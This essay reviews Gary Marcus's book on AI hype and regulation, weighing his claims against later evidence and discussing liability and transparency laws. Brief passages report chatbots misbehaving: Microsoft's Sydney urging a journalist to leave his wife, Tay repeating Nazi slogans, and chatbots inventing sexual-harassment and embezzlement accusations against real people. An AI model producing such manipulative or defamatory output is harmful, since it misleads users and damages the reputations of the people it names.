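# Gary Marcus's "Taming Silicon Valley": its case against AI hype and its programme for regulation

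## The book, its author and its main complaints

*Taming Silicon Valley* is a short book about artificial intelligence by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. MIT Press published it in September 2024, nearly two years after OpenAI's ChatGPT made chatbots a mass product. Marcus argues that current AI products are unreliable and oversold, and that the companies selling them have misled the public and influenced government policy. He wants citizens to press for regulation because he doubts that politicians who depend on campaign money will act on their own. He writes for general readers, mostly with American law in mind.

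Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. By his own account, he learned to program at eight, and at fifteen he wrote a Latin-to-English translator on a Commodore 64 home computer, which got him into college two years early. His doctoral research, under the psychologist Steven Pinker, dealt with the mistakes children make in the English past tense, such as "goed" for "went". He told Justin Hendrix in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024), an interview for the website Tech Policy Press, that it also dealt with neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections until its outputs match a set of examples. Marcus wanted to know how this differs from the way a child learns.

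Much of his later criticism of chatbots goes back to a 1998 experiment, which he described to Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*. He trained small neural networks on a very easy task, outputting the same number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks gave correct answers for some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolation, or handling cases that lie among their training examples, and poor at extrapolation, or handling cases outside them. His networks were tiny compared with the ones that run ChatGPT, so the experiment cannot by itself settle what large networks can do. Marcus thinks they have the same weakness, and says he predicted the false statements of today's chatbots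 in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*.

He also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, and sold it to Uber. In 2019 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI*, in which they argued that trustworthy AI would have to rest on reasoning, commonsense values and sound engineering.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Marcus reached a wider audience on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, began by playing an opening statement that ChatGPT had written and software had read in a voice cloned from his speeches. Marcus sat between Altman and Montgomery for more than three hours, though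 TechCrunch reported that the senators were largely interested in Altman.

All three witnesses wanted some rules. Altman suggested licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability, while Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Marcus asked for independent scientists to examine systems before release, in something like a clinical trial. He added that the world might eventually need a neutral international body for AI safety, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He called the situation a "perfect storm" of corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, weak regulation and inherent unreliability, a line he repeats in the book.

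In the book, Marcus introduces himself as the person who "dared to challenge" Altman that day. The opening exchanges were milder than this suggests. Altman called independent testing and public scorecards for AI models "a great idea", and Marcus said he was glad Altman had brought up evaluation before release. The challenge came during a discussion of jobs, when Marcus, wondering aloud whether he was allowed to, pointed out that Altman had been asked for his worst fear about AI and had not named it.

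### What generative AI is

Generative AI learns patterns from large amounts of existing material and uses them to produce text, images, sound or code. Chatbots run on one kind of generative AI, the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a huge body of writing to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to follow a given passage. To answer a question, the model adds a likely next piece to the passage and repeats this step until the answer is complete.

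That basic procedure has no step that compares the result with the world, and a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Marcus gave an example both in the Senate and in the book, in which a chatbot produced a false claim that a law professor in Washington had committed sexual harassment. The output cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

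### The four complaints

Marcus sets out four problems in his introduction, starting with the technology itself, which he calls "deeply flawed". He describes generative AI as "frequently wrong, and never in doubt". He classes ChatGPT as a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a liar cares about the truth and tries to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care either way. ChatGPT's makers cannot fully explain its mistakes. In one example, Marcus asked Microsoft's Copilot for rhymes with "some" and got a sentence about the sun shining on a grassy hillside. He expected that scaling, which means making the models larger and using more data and computing power, would not fix the problem.

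Marcus worries most that such errors are mixed in with so many good answers, because a system that is usually right lulls people into complacency and they miss its mistakes. Altman had told the senators that users are "pretty sophisticated" and know they must check what a model produces. But he also said he was worried that people would use their own judgement less as models improved, which is close to Marcus's fear. They disagree about how carefully people check now, a factual question that neither man's testimony settles.

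Marcus's next complaint is that the companies' actions do not match their talk of "Responsible AI", the industry's name for building AI with care for its effects. Most of them, he writes, disregard the rights of the artists and writers whose work they use for training, and ignore bias in their models. Many senior executives have said they fear losing control of AI, yet they keep racing to develop it. Talking to Hendrix, Marcus compared the companies to factories that dump chemicals in the river and leave everybody else to clean up. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, because it falls on people other than those who profit. He called it "a fig leaf, not a solution" when a company worth a trillion dollars or more gives a million to fight disinformation.

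Marcus's third complaint is hype. Entrepreneurs exaggerate because it helps them raise money, hardly anyone holds them accountable for broken promises, and journalists too often go along. Marcus thinks hype also helps companies politically, since they can ask for favours now by promising benefits that may never arrive. He cites OpenAI's submission to the British House of Lords in late 2023, in which the company said it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. Read strictly, the passage he quotes does not rule out paying for that material, but Marcus objects that OpenAI never mentioned the possibility.

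Marcus's last complaint is about the drift towards what he calls an AI oligarchy, in which a few large companies make most of the important decisions and governments outside Europe do too little to restrain them. He points to Meta's release of Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download and run. Some researchers feared that people would use open models to make biological weapons, while others saw no harm in them. Marcus calls the decision "tricky" and does not claim to know that Meta got it wrong. He objects that Meta made it internally when everyone else would have to live with the result. More reliable models would not resolve this complaint and would probably make it more pressing, since the companies that own them would matter more.

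### Tay, Sydney and the effect of ChatGPT

Marcus already disliked what social media had done, particularly Facebook's record on privacy, but until early 2023 he believed that Microsoft and Google were handling AI sensibly. He dates the change to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. He told Hendrix that the underlying technology was not very new to people in the field, but its popularity was a surprise. Within months 100 million people were using it, and AI went "almost overnight" from a research project to a "potential cash cow".

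To show the difference, he compares two Microsoft chatbots. In 2016 the company released Tay, which learned from its users, some of whom set out to corrupt it. In less than a day it was repeating Nazi slogans, and Microsoft switched it off. Microsoft released Sydney, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, in February 2023. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, Sydney wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The press coverage was dreadful, and Marcus expected Microsoft to withdraw the product, at least for a while, but the company made some minor changes and kept it running.

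Two incidents are weak evidence of a change of heart, especially when they differ this much. Tay was putting out Nazi slogans, while the Sydney episode was one very strange conversation with one journalist, so a company might reasonably shut down the first chatbot and repair the second. Marcus does have other evidence, however. It later emerged that Microsoft had been warned that Sydney might behave like this. Within weeks of the conversation, the company laid off a team that had worked on responsible AI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview that February: "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, in-house for years because it considered the system too unreliable to release, and Marcus writes that it gave up this caution under pressure from Microsoft. Together, these events make a fair case that competition changed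 what the companies were willing to release. They are weaker evidence that anybody's principles had changed, since the companies had little to lose by being cautious before there was a market.

### The plan of the book and the twelve threats

The book has three parts and an epilogue. Part I is what Marcus calls a reality check on generative AI. Part II deals with money, rhetoric and power. Its first chapter is titled "The moral descent of Silicon Valley", and the next two cover how the industry manipulates public opinion and government policy. Part III contains eleven policy demands and ends with a plea for research into a different kind of AI. The epilogue discusses what ordinary readers can do.

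Chapter 3, which closes Part I, is about the "twelve biggest immediate threats" of generative AI. Marcus takes them in this order:

1. disinformation, or falsehoods that people spread on purpose
2. manipulation of financial markets
3. accidental misinformation, when a model's errors pass for facts
4. defamation of real people
5. deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) of people who never consented
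6. a faster pace of crime
7. cyberattacks and biological weapons
8. bias and discrimination
9. loss of privacy and leaks of personal data
10. the taking of creative work without its owners' consent
11. over-reliance on unreliable systems
12. environmental costs

The list does not include human extinction. Several of the threats don't require the technology to be intelligent or accurate, so Marcus can take them seriously while considering it poor. For his Senate appearance, he had a friend use ChatGPT to write a story about space aliens who conspire with Congress to keep humanity on one planet. It took a few minutes and included invented officials and a made-up quotation from Elon Musk. A program that produces text regardless of whether it is true can work well for propaganda even though it is a bad source of medical advice. More reliable models should reduce the third, fourth and eleventh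 threats. They would not reduce the first and fifth, which come from fluent imitation, something the models already do well.

The evidence in the introduction is uneven. Some of it is solid, such as the voice clones of Joe Biden that someone used in early 2024 to keep voters away from the New Hampshire primary. In Slovakia's 2023 election, a faked recording made the leading candidate sound as if he were planning to rig the vote, and he lost. Marcus writes only that the fake "may" have turned the result, and the order of events supports no stronger claim. His suggestion that deepfake pornography is "perhaps doubling every six months" has weaker support. He cites a September 2021 article about expert-made video deepfakes in general, published more than a year before ChatGPT. Michael M. Rosen, in the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs*, objects that Marcus offers little evidence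 that digital fakes do more damage to politics than the distortions people have long produced by hand. The objection is reasonable for 2024, but it does not address Marcus's point about cost, which is that a campaign of lies once needed a staff and now needs very little.

"I don't think we should stop building AI," Marcus writes, and he says he loves the technology and desperately wants it to succeed. He hopes for AI that could speed up drug discovery, improve agriculture and help with problems such as dementia and climate change. But he thinks the industry is building "the wrong kind of AI", and that better methods under more responsible leadership would bring those benefits closer.

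Most of the early reviews were favourable. Kirkus Reviews gave *Taming Silicon Valley* a starred review and praised Marcus's "passion and expertise", although its reviewer thought some of the proposals "more hopeful than realistic". Publishers Weekly called the book "shrewd and levelheaded", while Rosen found it one-sided and short on nuance.

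## Whether generative AI is unreliable and oversold

Marcus's case combines three claims: LLMs are unreliable because of how they work, companies exaggerate what the models can do, and scaling will not make them reliable. He usually argues for these claims together, but one can be true when another is false. A company can exaggerate what a reliable product does, and a design that always allows errors may still make far fewer of them as models grow.

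### Statistics in place of reasoning

Marcus says an LLM approximates the way people use language extremely well. But he told Hoffmann that approximating a function is different from learning it. He borrows a distinction from philosophy, in which the intension of "even number" is its abstract meaning and its extension is the list of all even numbers. He says neural networks work from the list, and that is how he explains why his small networks failed on odd numbers.

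For readers without a technical background, Marcus uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. He says LLMs have only something like System 1. He therefore thinks nobody can rely on an instruction such as "don't hallucinate", because a model would have to check its own sentences against the facts to obey it. He told Hendrix about a chatbot that invented a pet chicken named Henrietta, and said such systems could not search the web to find out whether the chicken existed. That claim was too strong even in 2024, since Microsoft had already built Sydney into its Bing search engine, though a model that can search may still misread what it finds.

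His favourite demonstration was an altered river-crossing puzzle. In the usual version, which DailyAI took from Wikipedia, a farmer must get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one item. Without him there, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. He can do it in seven crossings by taking the goat over, returning for the wolf, bringing the goat back, taking the cabbage over and returning for the goat. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved this version, but the puzzle was almost certainly in its training data.

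In Marcus's version, a man and a woman have a boat and want to cross the river, so they can simply cross together. In the answer he described to Hendrix, the man crossed in the boat, left it there, swam back, somehow recovered the boat and then fetched the woman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had sent him the example. Mind Matters (2024) described a similar puzzle, also forwarded by Hofstadter, with a man, a goat and a boat. ChatGPT had the man return in a boat that had never left the first bank, and then added a cabbage. The cabbage suggests that the model produced something like the familiar solution, with its repeated return trips, though the new puzzle didn't call for them.

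This is good evidence that chatbots of the time relied on familiar patterns where Marcus's ten-year-old daughter saw the answer at once. It is much weaker evidence about what LLMs can ever do. Hofstadter did not know which version of ChatGPT had produced the goat answer, and nobody can tell from a few striking failures how often a model fails.

### The neurosymbolic remedy

Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules, facts and logical reasoning, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. A rule such as "output x, whatever x is" copies odd numbers as readily as even ones, without training. A program that tracked the positions of the man, the woman and the boat could reject any plan in which somebody rows a boat that is on the other bank. People have to write the rules, though, and decades of effort never produced enough of them to handle ordinary language. Neural networks are good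 at this kind of loose, pattern-filled material, so Marcus would use each method for what it does well.

Marcus points to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and whose makers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, as a hybrid that already works. He does not think combining the two methods would be enough to produce a system that could watch something and build a structured account of how it works. He wants governments to fund research into such alternatives.

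Marcus argued against scaling before the book appeared. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he wrote that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines in the book as AI at least as powerful and flexible as human intelligence. By September 2024 he could add that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 two years earlier and that nothing since had solved the problems of reasoning or hallucination.

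### How the book says companies make hype

The charge of exaggeration rests on different evidence, mostly about publicity. In *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, a book chapter printed in Fortune, Marcus (2024) describes two videos. In one, from October 2019, OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. Marcus read the research paper and called the video "a kind of bait-and-switch". Others had worked out how to solve the puzzle years earlier, so OpenAI's contribution was getting the fingers to turn the cube, and the cube itself contained Bluetooth sensors. OpenAI closed the project within a couple of years.

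In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person draw and comment as they drew. Google had made the video from still shots and dubbed the conversation afterwards, as the journalist Parmy Olson and others worked out and Google later conceded. Google's share price had briefly risen 5 percent. This example is more damaging than that of the robot, which did turn the cube, because Google had no product that could do what viewers thought they saw.

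The broken promises Marcus complains of go back to the field's early decades. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, said in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin promised driverless cars for everyone in five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised a fleet of Tesla robotaxis for 2020. Marcus told Hendrix that issuing promises had become "free currency". These cases show that people in the industry exaggerate and profit from it, but the technology could still arrive later than promised.

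### Marcus's own forecasts

Marcus made enough predictions in the book and the interviews around it to be held to the same standard. The entry on driverless cars is a description of 2024 rather than a prediction, but he used it to argue that the technology was not ready.

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 will be "significantly delayed or not meet expectations" | Released in August 2025; a modest step forward | Largely right, but loosely worded |
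| OpenAI will "someday" look like the WeWork of AI | No collapse so far | No deadline, so not yet due |
| AGI is years, perhaps decades, away | Not here after two years | Right so far, but too loose to fail soon |
| Driverless cars are prototypes, not reliable enough to scale up worldwide | A large service in US cities, with freeway rides paused | "Prototypes" is out of date; "worldwide" still holds |
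| Musk is wrong that AGI will arrive by the end of 2025 | It did not arrive | Right |

Marcus forecast that GPT-5 would be delayed or "not meet expectations", which gave him two ways to be right, and he never specified whose expectations he meant. The claim of delay is weak, because OpenAI released the model 29 months after GPT-4 and the wait between GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been longer. The claim about expectations has better support. The nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, listed METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader, Grok 4. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably compelling arguments for expecting something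 like eight hours by then. He concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

Marcus guesses that OpenAI's valuation will prove as inflated as that of WeWork, an office-rental company that investors valued at $47 billion in 2019 and that went bankrupt in 2023. Only years of large profits could refute this, since a high share price may itself be inflated.

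Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. That month California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into an area closed for construction, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A service of that size is well past the prototype stage but still a long way from worldwide deployment.

Marcus's best forecast is the one he offered to back with money, which had a date and could clearly be proved wrong. When Musk predicted AGI by the end of 2025, Marcus proposed a $1 million bet against it, and a friend raised the offer to $10 million. Musk never replied.

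### What models could do by late 2026

The capability figures are harder to reconcile with the book's argument. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, but METR has since changed the tasks, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The growth is much more certain than any single figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in METR's estimates of human working time could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

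METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do anything a person can do in 27 hours. One of the main researchers behind the measure also stressed, in a note for METR (2026), that the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work unattended.

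Marcus had made some of these points in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, when the horizon stood at sixteen hours. His main objection was to the 50 percent success rate, because he had always said that reliability was what was missing. When METR required 80 percent success instead, GPT-5's horizon fell from 2 hours 17 minutes to 25 minutes. He also warned against the "trillion pound baby fallacy", the assumption that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling. But he acknowledged that the 80 percent curve has the same general shape as the 50 percent one, which means that the horizon still grows under the stricter standard.

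Evidence from ordinary work supports him more strongly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Models also lag on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, newer models improved on test design, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

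Hallucination has not gone away either. In October and November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. The rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate excludes questions answered correctly, so a model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, guesses wrongly at five and declines the other five has a rate of 50 percent, although only five of its answers are false.

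Meanwhile, AI has proved major open conjectures. Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) lists among recent results a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. It also reports a mix of fascination and unease among mathematicians.

These results make several of Marcus's descriptions out of date. He told Hoffmann that generative AI does not work for formal reasoning, and told Hendrix that ChatGPT worked only "in certain limited domains like brainstorming". Neither description fits systems that prove theorems and complete software tasks longer than a working day. The book's prediction that companies would struggle to put GPT-4 and GPT-5 into extensive daily use looks wrong, at least for programming. "Frequently wrong, and never in doubt" still describes some models on questions they can't answer, but it describes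 Gemini 4 Argon poorly, because that model usually declines to answer such questions.

### Rosen's objection

In his Washington Free Beacon review, Rosen also argued that such faults come from the people who build AI, who can fix them. When Gemini drew Black founding fathers and women on the Apollo 11 mission, Marcus took this as evidence that nobody knows how to make reliable guardrails. Rosen replied that Google's guardrails rested on unsound assumptions about diversity, which the company then corrected. One user also reported that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 would not draw Black African doctors treating white children. Marcus explained that the program "can't separate the world from the statistics of its data-set". Rosen took this as a concession, because OpenAI could clean up the data and, he said, had done so.

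Marcus had answered a similar argument from the blogger Scott Alexander in 2022. Alexander's *My Bet*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a cycle in which Marcus finds trivial tasks that a new model fails, a bigger model then does them, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones. In a reply quoted in the same blog's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Marcus said that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had probably gone up, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

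He is right that repairing an example may leave its cause in place. A later model may solve a famous puzzle only because the answer is now in its training data. But if every repair counts as another example, no number of repairs could prove him wrong. Rates across many questions are a better test, and the Artificial Analysis figures support Rosen's view in one important respect. They range from 4 to 59 percent among leading models, which suggests that builders have a lot of control over how often their products guess. The figures are weaker evidence that builders can remove the fault entirely, since a model can lower its rate by declining to answer, without answering any more questions correctly.

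### Marcus on the mathematics results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results, comprising 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, responded the next day that the real news was what OpenAI had left out: the model's architecture, its training, how often it failed, and whether it produced each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs line by line. Without these details, he wrote, the system might be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever".

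The complaint about secrecy is fair, though part of the missing information soon came out. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that month, in *New Math from OpenAI*, that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That implies the model made at least some progress on roughly one problem in eleven.

Marcus returned to the subject in November, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and had relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He likened the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry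 Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

Deep Blue is a poor comparison, because it could only play chess, while people use Claude for programming, writing and much else. The point about human guidance applies less well to OpenAI's results, if most of them came from a single prompt. Marcus has a stronger point about checking. When a program can test an answer automatically, developers can train a model on its successes and discard its failures. He says he predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and METR's results on judgement tasks fit that prediction.

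### Who gets the credit for Claude Code

Marcus does not treat recent progress as a defeat. His April 2026 article *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* gives that description to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." His evidence was leaked source code. At its centre he found a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, built from the kind of IF-THEN rules that the founders of AI would have recognised.

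The leak is better evidence for the label than for the explanation. Source code shows how a program is put together, but not which part made it improve. Finding that out would require testing the same rules with an older and a newer LLM, and the same LLM with and without the rules. There is also reason to think the LLM provides most of the program's ability. Programmers have had IF-THEN rules for some seventy years, but no collection of them could turn an ordinary English request into a working program. The LLM reads the request and writes the code, while the rules around it decide when to call the model and what to do with its output.

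Marcus defines neurosymbolic AI so broadly that it is fairly easy to vindicate him. Under his definition, any system that calls code is partly symbolic, including Code Interpreter, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023. By that standard, the industry was already selling neurosymbolic AI when he wrote that it was building the wrong kind of AI. But he had held his position since at least 2018, when he wrote that deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, should remain in use as one tool among many.

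His defence is stronger on reliability than on ability. An LLM can propose a proof or a piece of code, but the assurance that it is right comes from a checker such as Lean or a test that runs the program. Most questions of fact or judgement have no such check, so users still depend on the model's own output. Marcus regards Claude Code as only a beginning. He calls its symbolic code "a mess" and thinks trustworthy AI will also need explicit knowledge, better reasoning and internal models of how the world works.

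## Industry influence on policy and the eleven demands for regulation

Marcus doubts that companies will make their products trustworthy unless the law forces them to. He blames the industry's political influence for how little American law has required of them.

### How companies hold off regulation

According to the book, technology companies use lobbyists and political donations to weaken or delay rules. In *We can’t trust the fox to guard the henhouse*, Marcus recalled that he was making his last check of the manuscript when he learned of a new government commission made up largely of technology chief executives. He called it "regulatory capture all over again", meaning that companies had gained control of the rules that were supposed to restrain them.

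Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* put the corporate share of European Parliament members' meetings on AI at 66 percent for part of 2023, up from 56 percent in 2019–22. For senior European Commission officials, the share was 86 percent. These figures show that companies had a great deal of access, but not that they got their way, and the EU still adopted its AI Act in 2024.

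Companies also offer voluntary commitments in place of binding ones. They can drop these promises when keeping them becomes expensive, which is why Marcus says the fox can't guard the henhouse. In September 2026, the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House to "self-police". Two months later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found "no new laws, no real enforcement".

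Others have argued that governments should wait for proof of harm. In May 2023 Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, said at the World Economic Forum that there had to be "at least a little bit of harm" before anyone regulated AI, and asked whether anybody had suffered even a thousand dollars in damage. In reply, Marcus cites the fake Biden phone calls, which came eight months later. Schwarz had a reasonable point, since rules written too early may miss the real problem. But his test works badly for disinformation, which does a little damage to many people and is hard to trace. Marcus suspects that companies like the test for this reason. He compares them to cigarette makers, who kept asking for better studies when the evidence was already in.

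Opponents of regulation also warn that it would kill start-ups. Marcus quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called this "sheer drivel" because sandwich shops and hairdressers face far more regulation than AI companies and still open in the tens of thousands every year. Russell's comparison shows that small businesses can survive regulation, but a small AI company might still be unable to afford a particular rule, since an audit of a large model costs much more than a kitchen inspection.

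Marcus also accuses Altman of giving the Senate an incomplete answer. In 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked about his finances, Altman said that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. He did not mention that he owned stock in Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run, which owned stock in OpenAI. Marcus thinks this indirect stake was probably worth tens of millions of dollars. The senators were relying on Altman's policy advice and had reason to want to know what he stood to gain, although the omission does not prove anything about whether the advice was good.

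The book calls regulatory capture and inertia, in which nothing passes, the "twin enemies" of good policy, and Marcus thinks the public is losing to both. They are hard to fight together because the quickest way to overcome inertia is to pass whatever the largest companies will accept, which invites capture, while fear of capture gives legislators a reason to pass nothing. Marcus argues that regulation need not hold an industry back, citing examples from Mark MacCarthy's *Regulating Digital Industries*, which describes how regulation helped American radio get started in the 1920s and aviation in the 1930s. Broadcasters needed somebody to allocate frequencies, and airlines needed somebody to coordinate the airspace.

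### The eleven demands

Marcus says his eleven demands should be "non-negotiable". He told Hendrix that he had tried to write the shortest list he could and wished it could contain a single item. In the book's order, they are:

1. Data rights: people whose work trains a model should have a say in its use and receive payment, perhaps in small recurring sums like music royalties.
2. Privacy: companies should not collect or exploit personal information without permission.
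3. Transparency: companies should disclose their data, algorithms and sources, the environmental and labour costs of their products, and more about their own conduct.
4. Liability: companies should pay for the harm their products cause.
5. AI literacy: the public should learn what AI can and cannot do.
6. Independent oversight: scientists from outside the industry should help make policy and check that products are safe.
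7. Layered oversight: several kinds of check should apply, so that safety does not depend on a single one.
8. Incentives: taxes should reward companies for building AI that benefits society.
9. An AI agency: a permanent body with expert staff should adapt the rules as the technology changes.
10. International governance: countries should coordinate their rules and research. Marcus proposed a CERN for AI as early as 2017.
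11. Research into trustworthy AI: governments should fund approaches that the industry neglects.

The publisher's blurb for Marcus's book mentions only "eight suggestions". These may be the first eight of his eleven demands, since the blurb gives their range as data rights to tax reform.

### One false accusation

The chatbot's false accusation of sexual harassment against a Washington law professor is a useful test of these demands. If the law had required the company to link each claim about a real person to a page, readers could have opened the link and seen at once that the newspaper article cited for the accusation did not exist.

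A list of the training data would have helped less, because it might have confirmed that the model had never been trained on such an article but could not have explained the accusation. Marcus told Hendrix that generative AI cannot trace its output to its sources, because it breaks its training material into small pieces and loses track of their origins.

Liability would give the professor somebody to sue. Marcus doubted that existing law covered the case, because defamation usually depends on intent and a machine has none. The gap is real, but he describes it loosely, since American courts look at the publisher's fault. A private person must usually show at least negligence, while a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A company can often truthfully say that nobody there knew what its chatbot would write.

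In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes and found that Walters had not proved even negligence. Congress could change the outcome of such cases with a law that made companies liable for false accusations whether or not they were careless. A milder law might make a company liable only if it failed to act on a complaint.

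Before release, testers could ask a chatbot about thousands of real people and count how often it invented a crime. They would not catch every false statement, but they would learn how common such statements were. The company could then make the model look up sources or decline the question. An agency could decide what rate was too high, take complaints and order corrections, so the professor would not have to pay for a lawsuit. Without an agency, these decisions stay with the company, and Microsoft kept its chatbots on the market after one of them made the accusation.

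### Transparency

Lawmakers have done more about transparency than about most of the other demands. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training material, including the websites that supplied the most text. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

Two California AI laws took effect in January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers to describe the datasets used to train their generative AI products and to state whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. SB 53, which covers the most powerful models, requires large developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

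These laws require much less than Marcus wants. He asks for a complete list of training material so that society can work out how to pay the people who made it. A novelist may learn from a summary that a company used a large collection of books, but she will rarely learn whether hers was among them, and none of these laws gives her a right to payment.

Congress could also override the California laws. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's proposal. A bill by Senator Ted Cruz, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, the Center for American Progress calls the bill a mechanism for "broad federal deregulation".

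### Lawsuits or regulation

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley made the strongest case for relying on liability alone. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He suggested a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue, individually or in a class action. Altman thought people could already sue under other laws but agreed that clearer laws would be good.

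Marcus objected that Hawley's plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and work too slowly, since a case can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. So far Hawley has had the stronger argument, because although Congress passed a law against sexual deepfakes in 2025, by December 2026 it had not passed a general law on AI safety. Hawley also pointed out that a company may change its behaviour because it fears an enormous lawsuit, long before any verdict.

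Marcus had a better argument about harms that lawsuits handle badly. If a foreign government produces billions of pieces of misinformation, no single victim can show much damage, and the culprit is out of reach. He also noted that nobody knew whether chatbots were covered by Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

The argument returned in September 2026, when the investor Joe Lonsdale called for AI companies to be liable for harm and argued against regulating them. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, shared the interview. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agreed that the companies should be liable but said this was no argument against regulation. He wrote that aviation has and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official,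 added that cars, drugs and financial services also have government standards, verification and incident reporting alongside liability.

The aviation comparison is persuasive because regulation and lawsuits serve different purposes. Regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft before anyone dies, while lawsuits compensate people after a crash and punish mistakes that regulators missed. The two also support each other. Courts can measure a company's conduct against a safety standard, and victims can use compulsory incident reports as evidence they could not have collected themselves.

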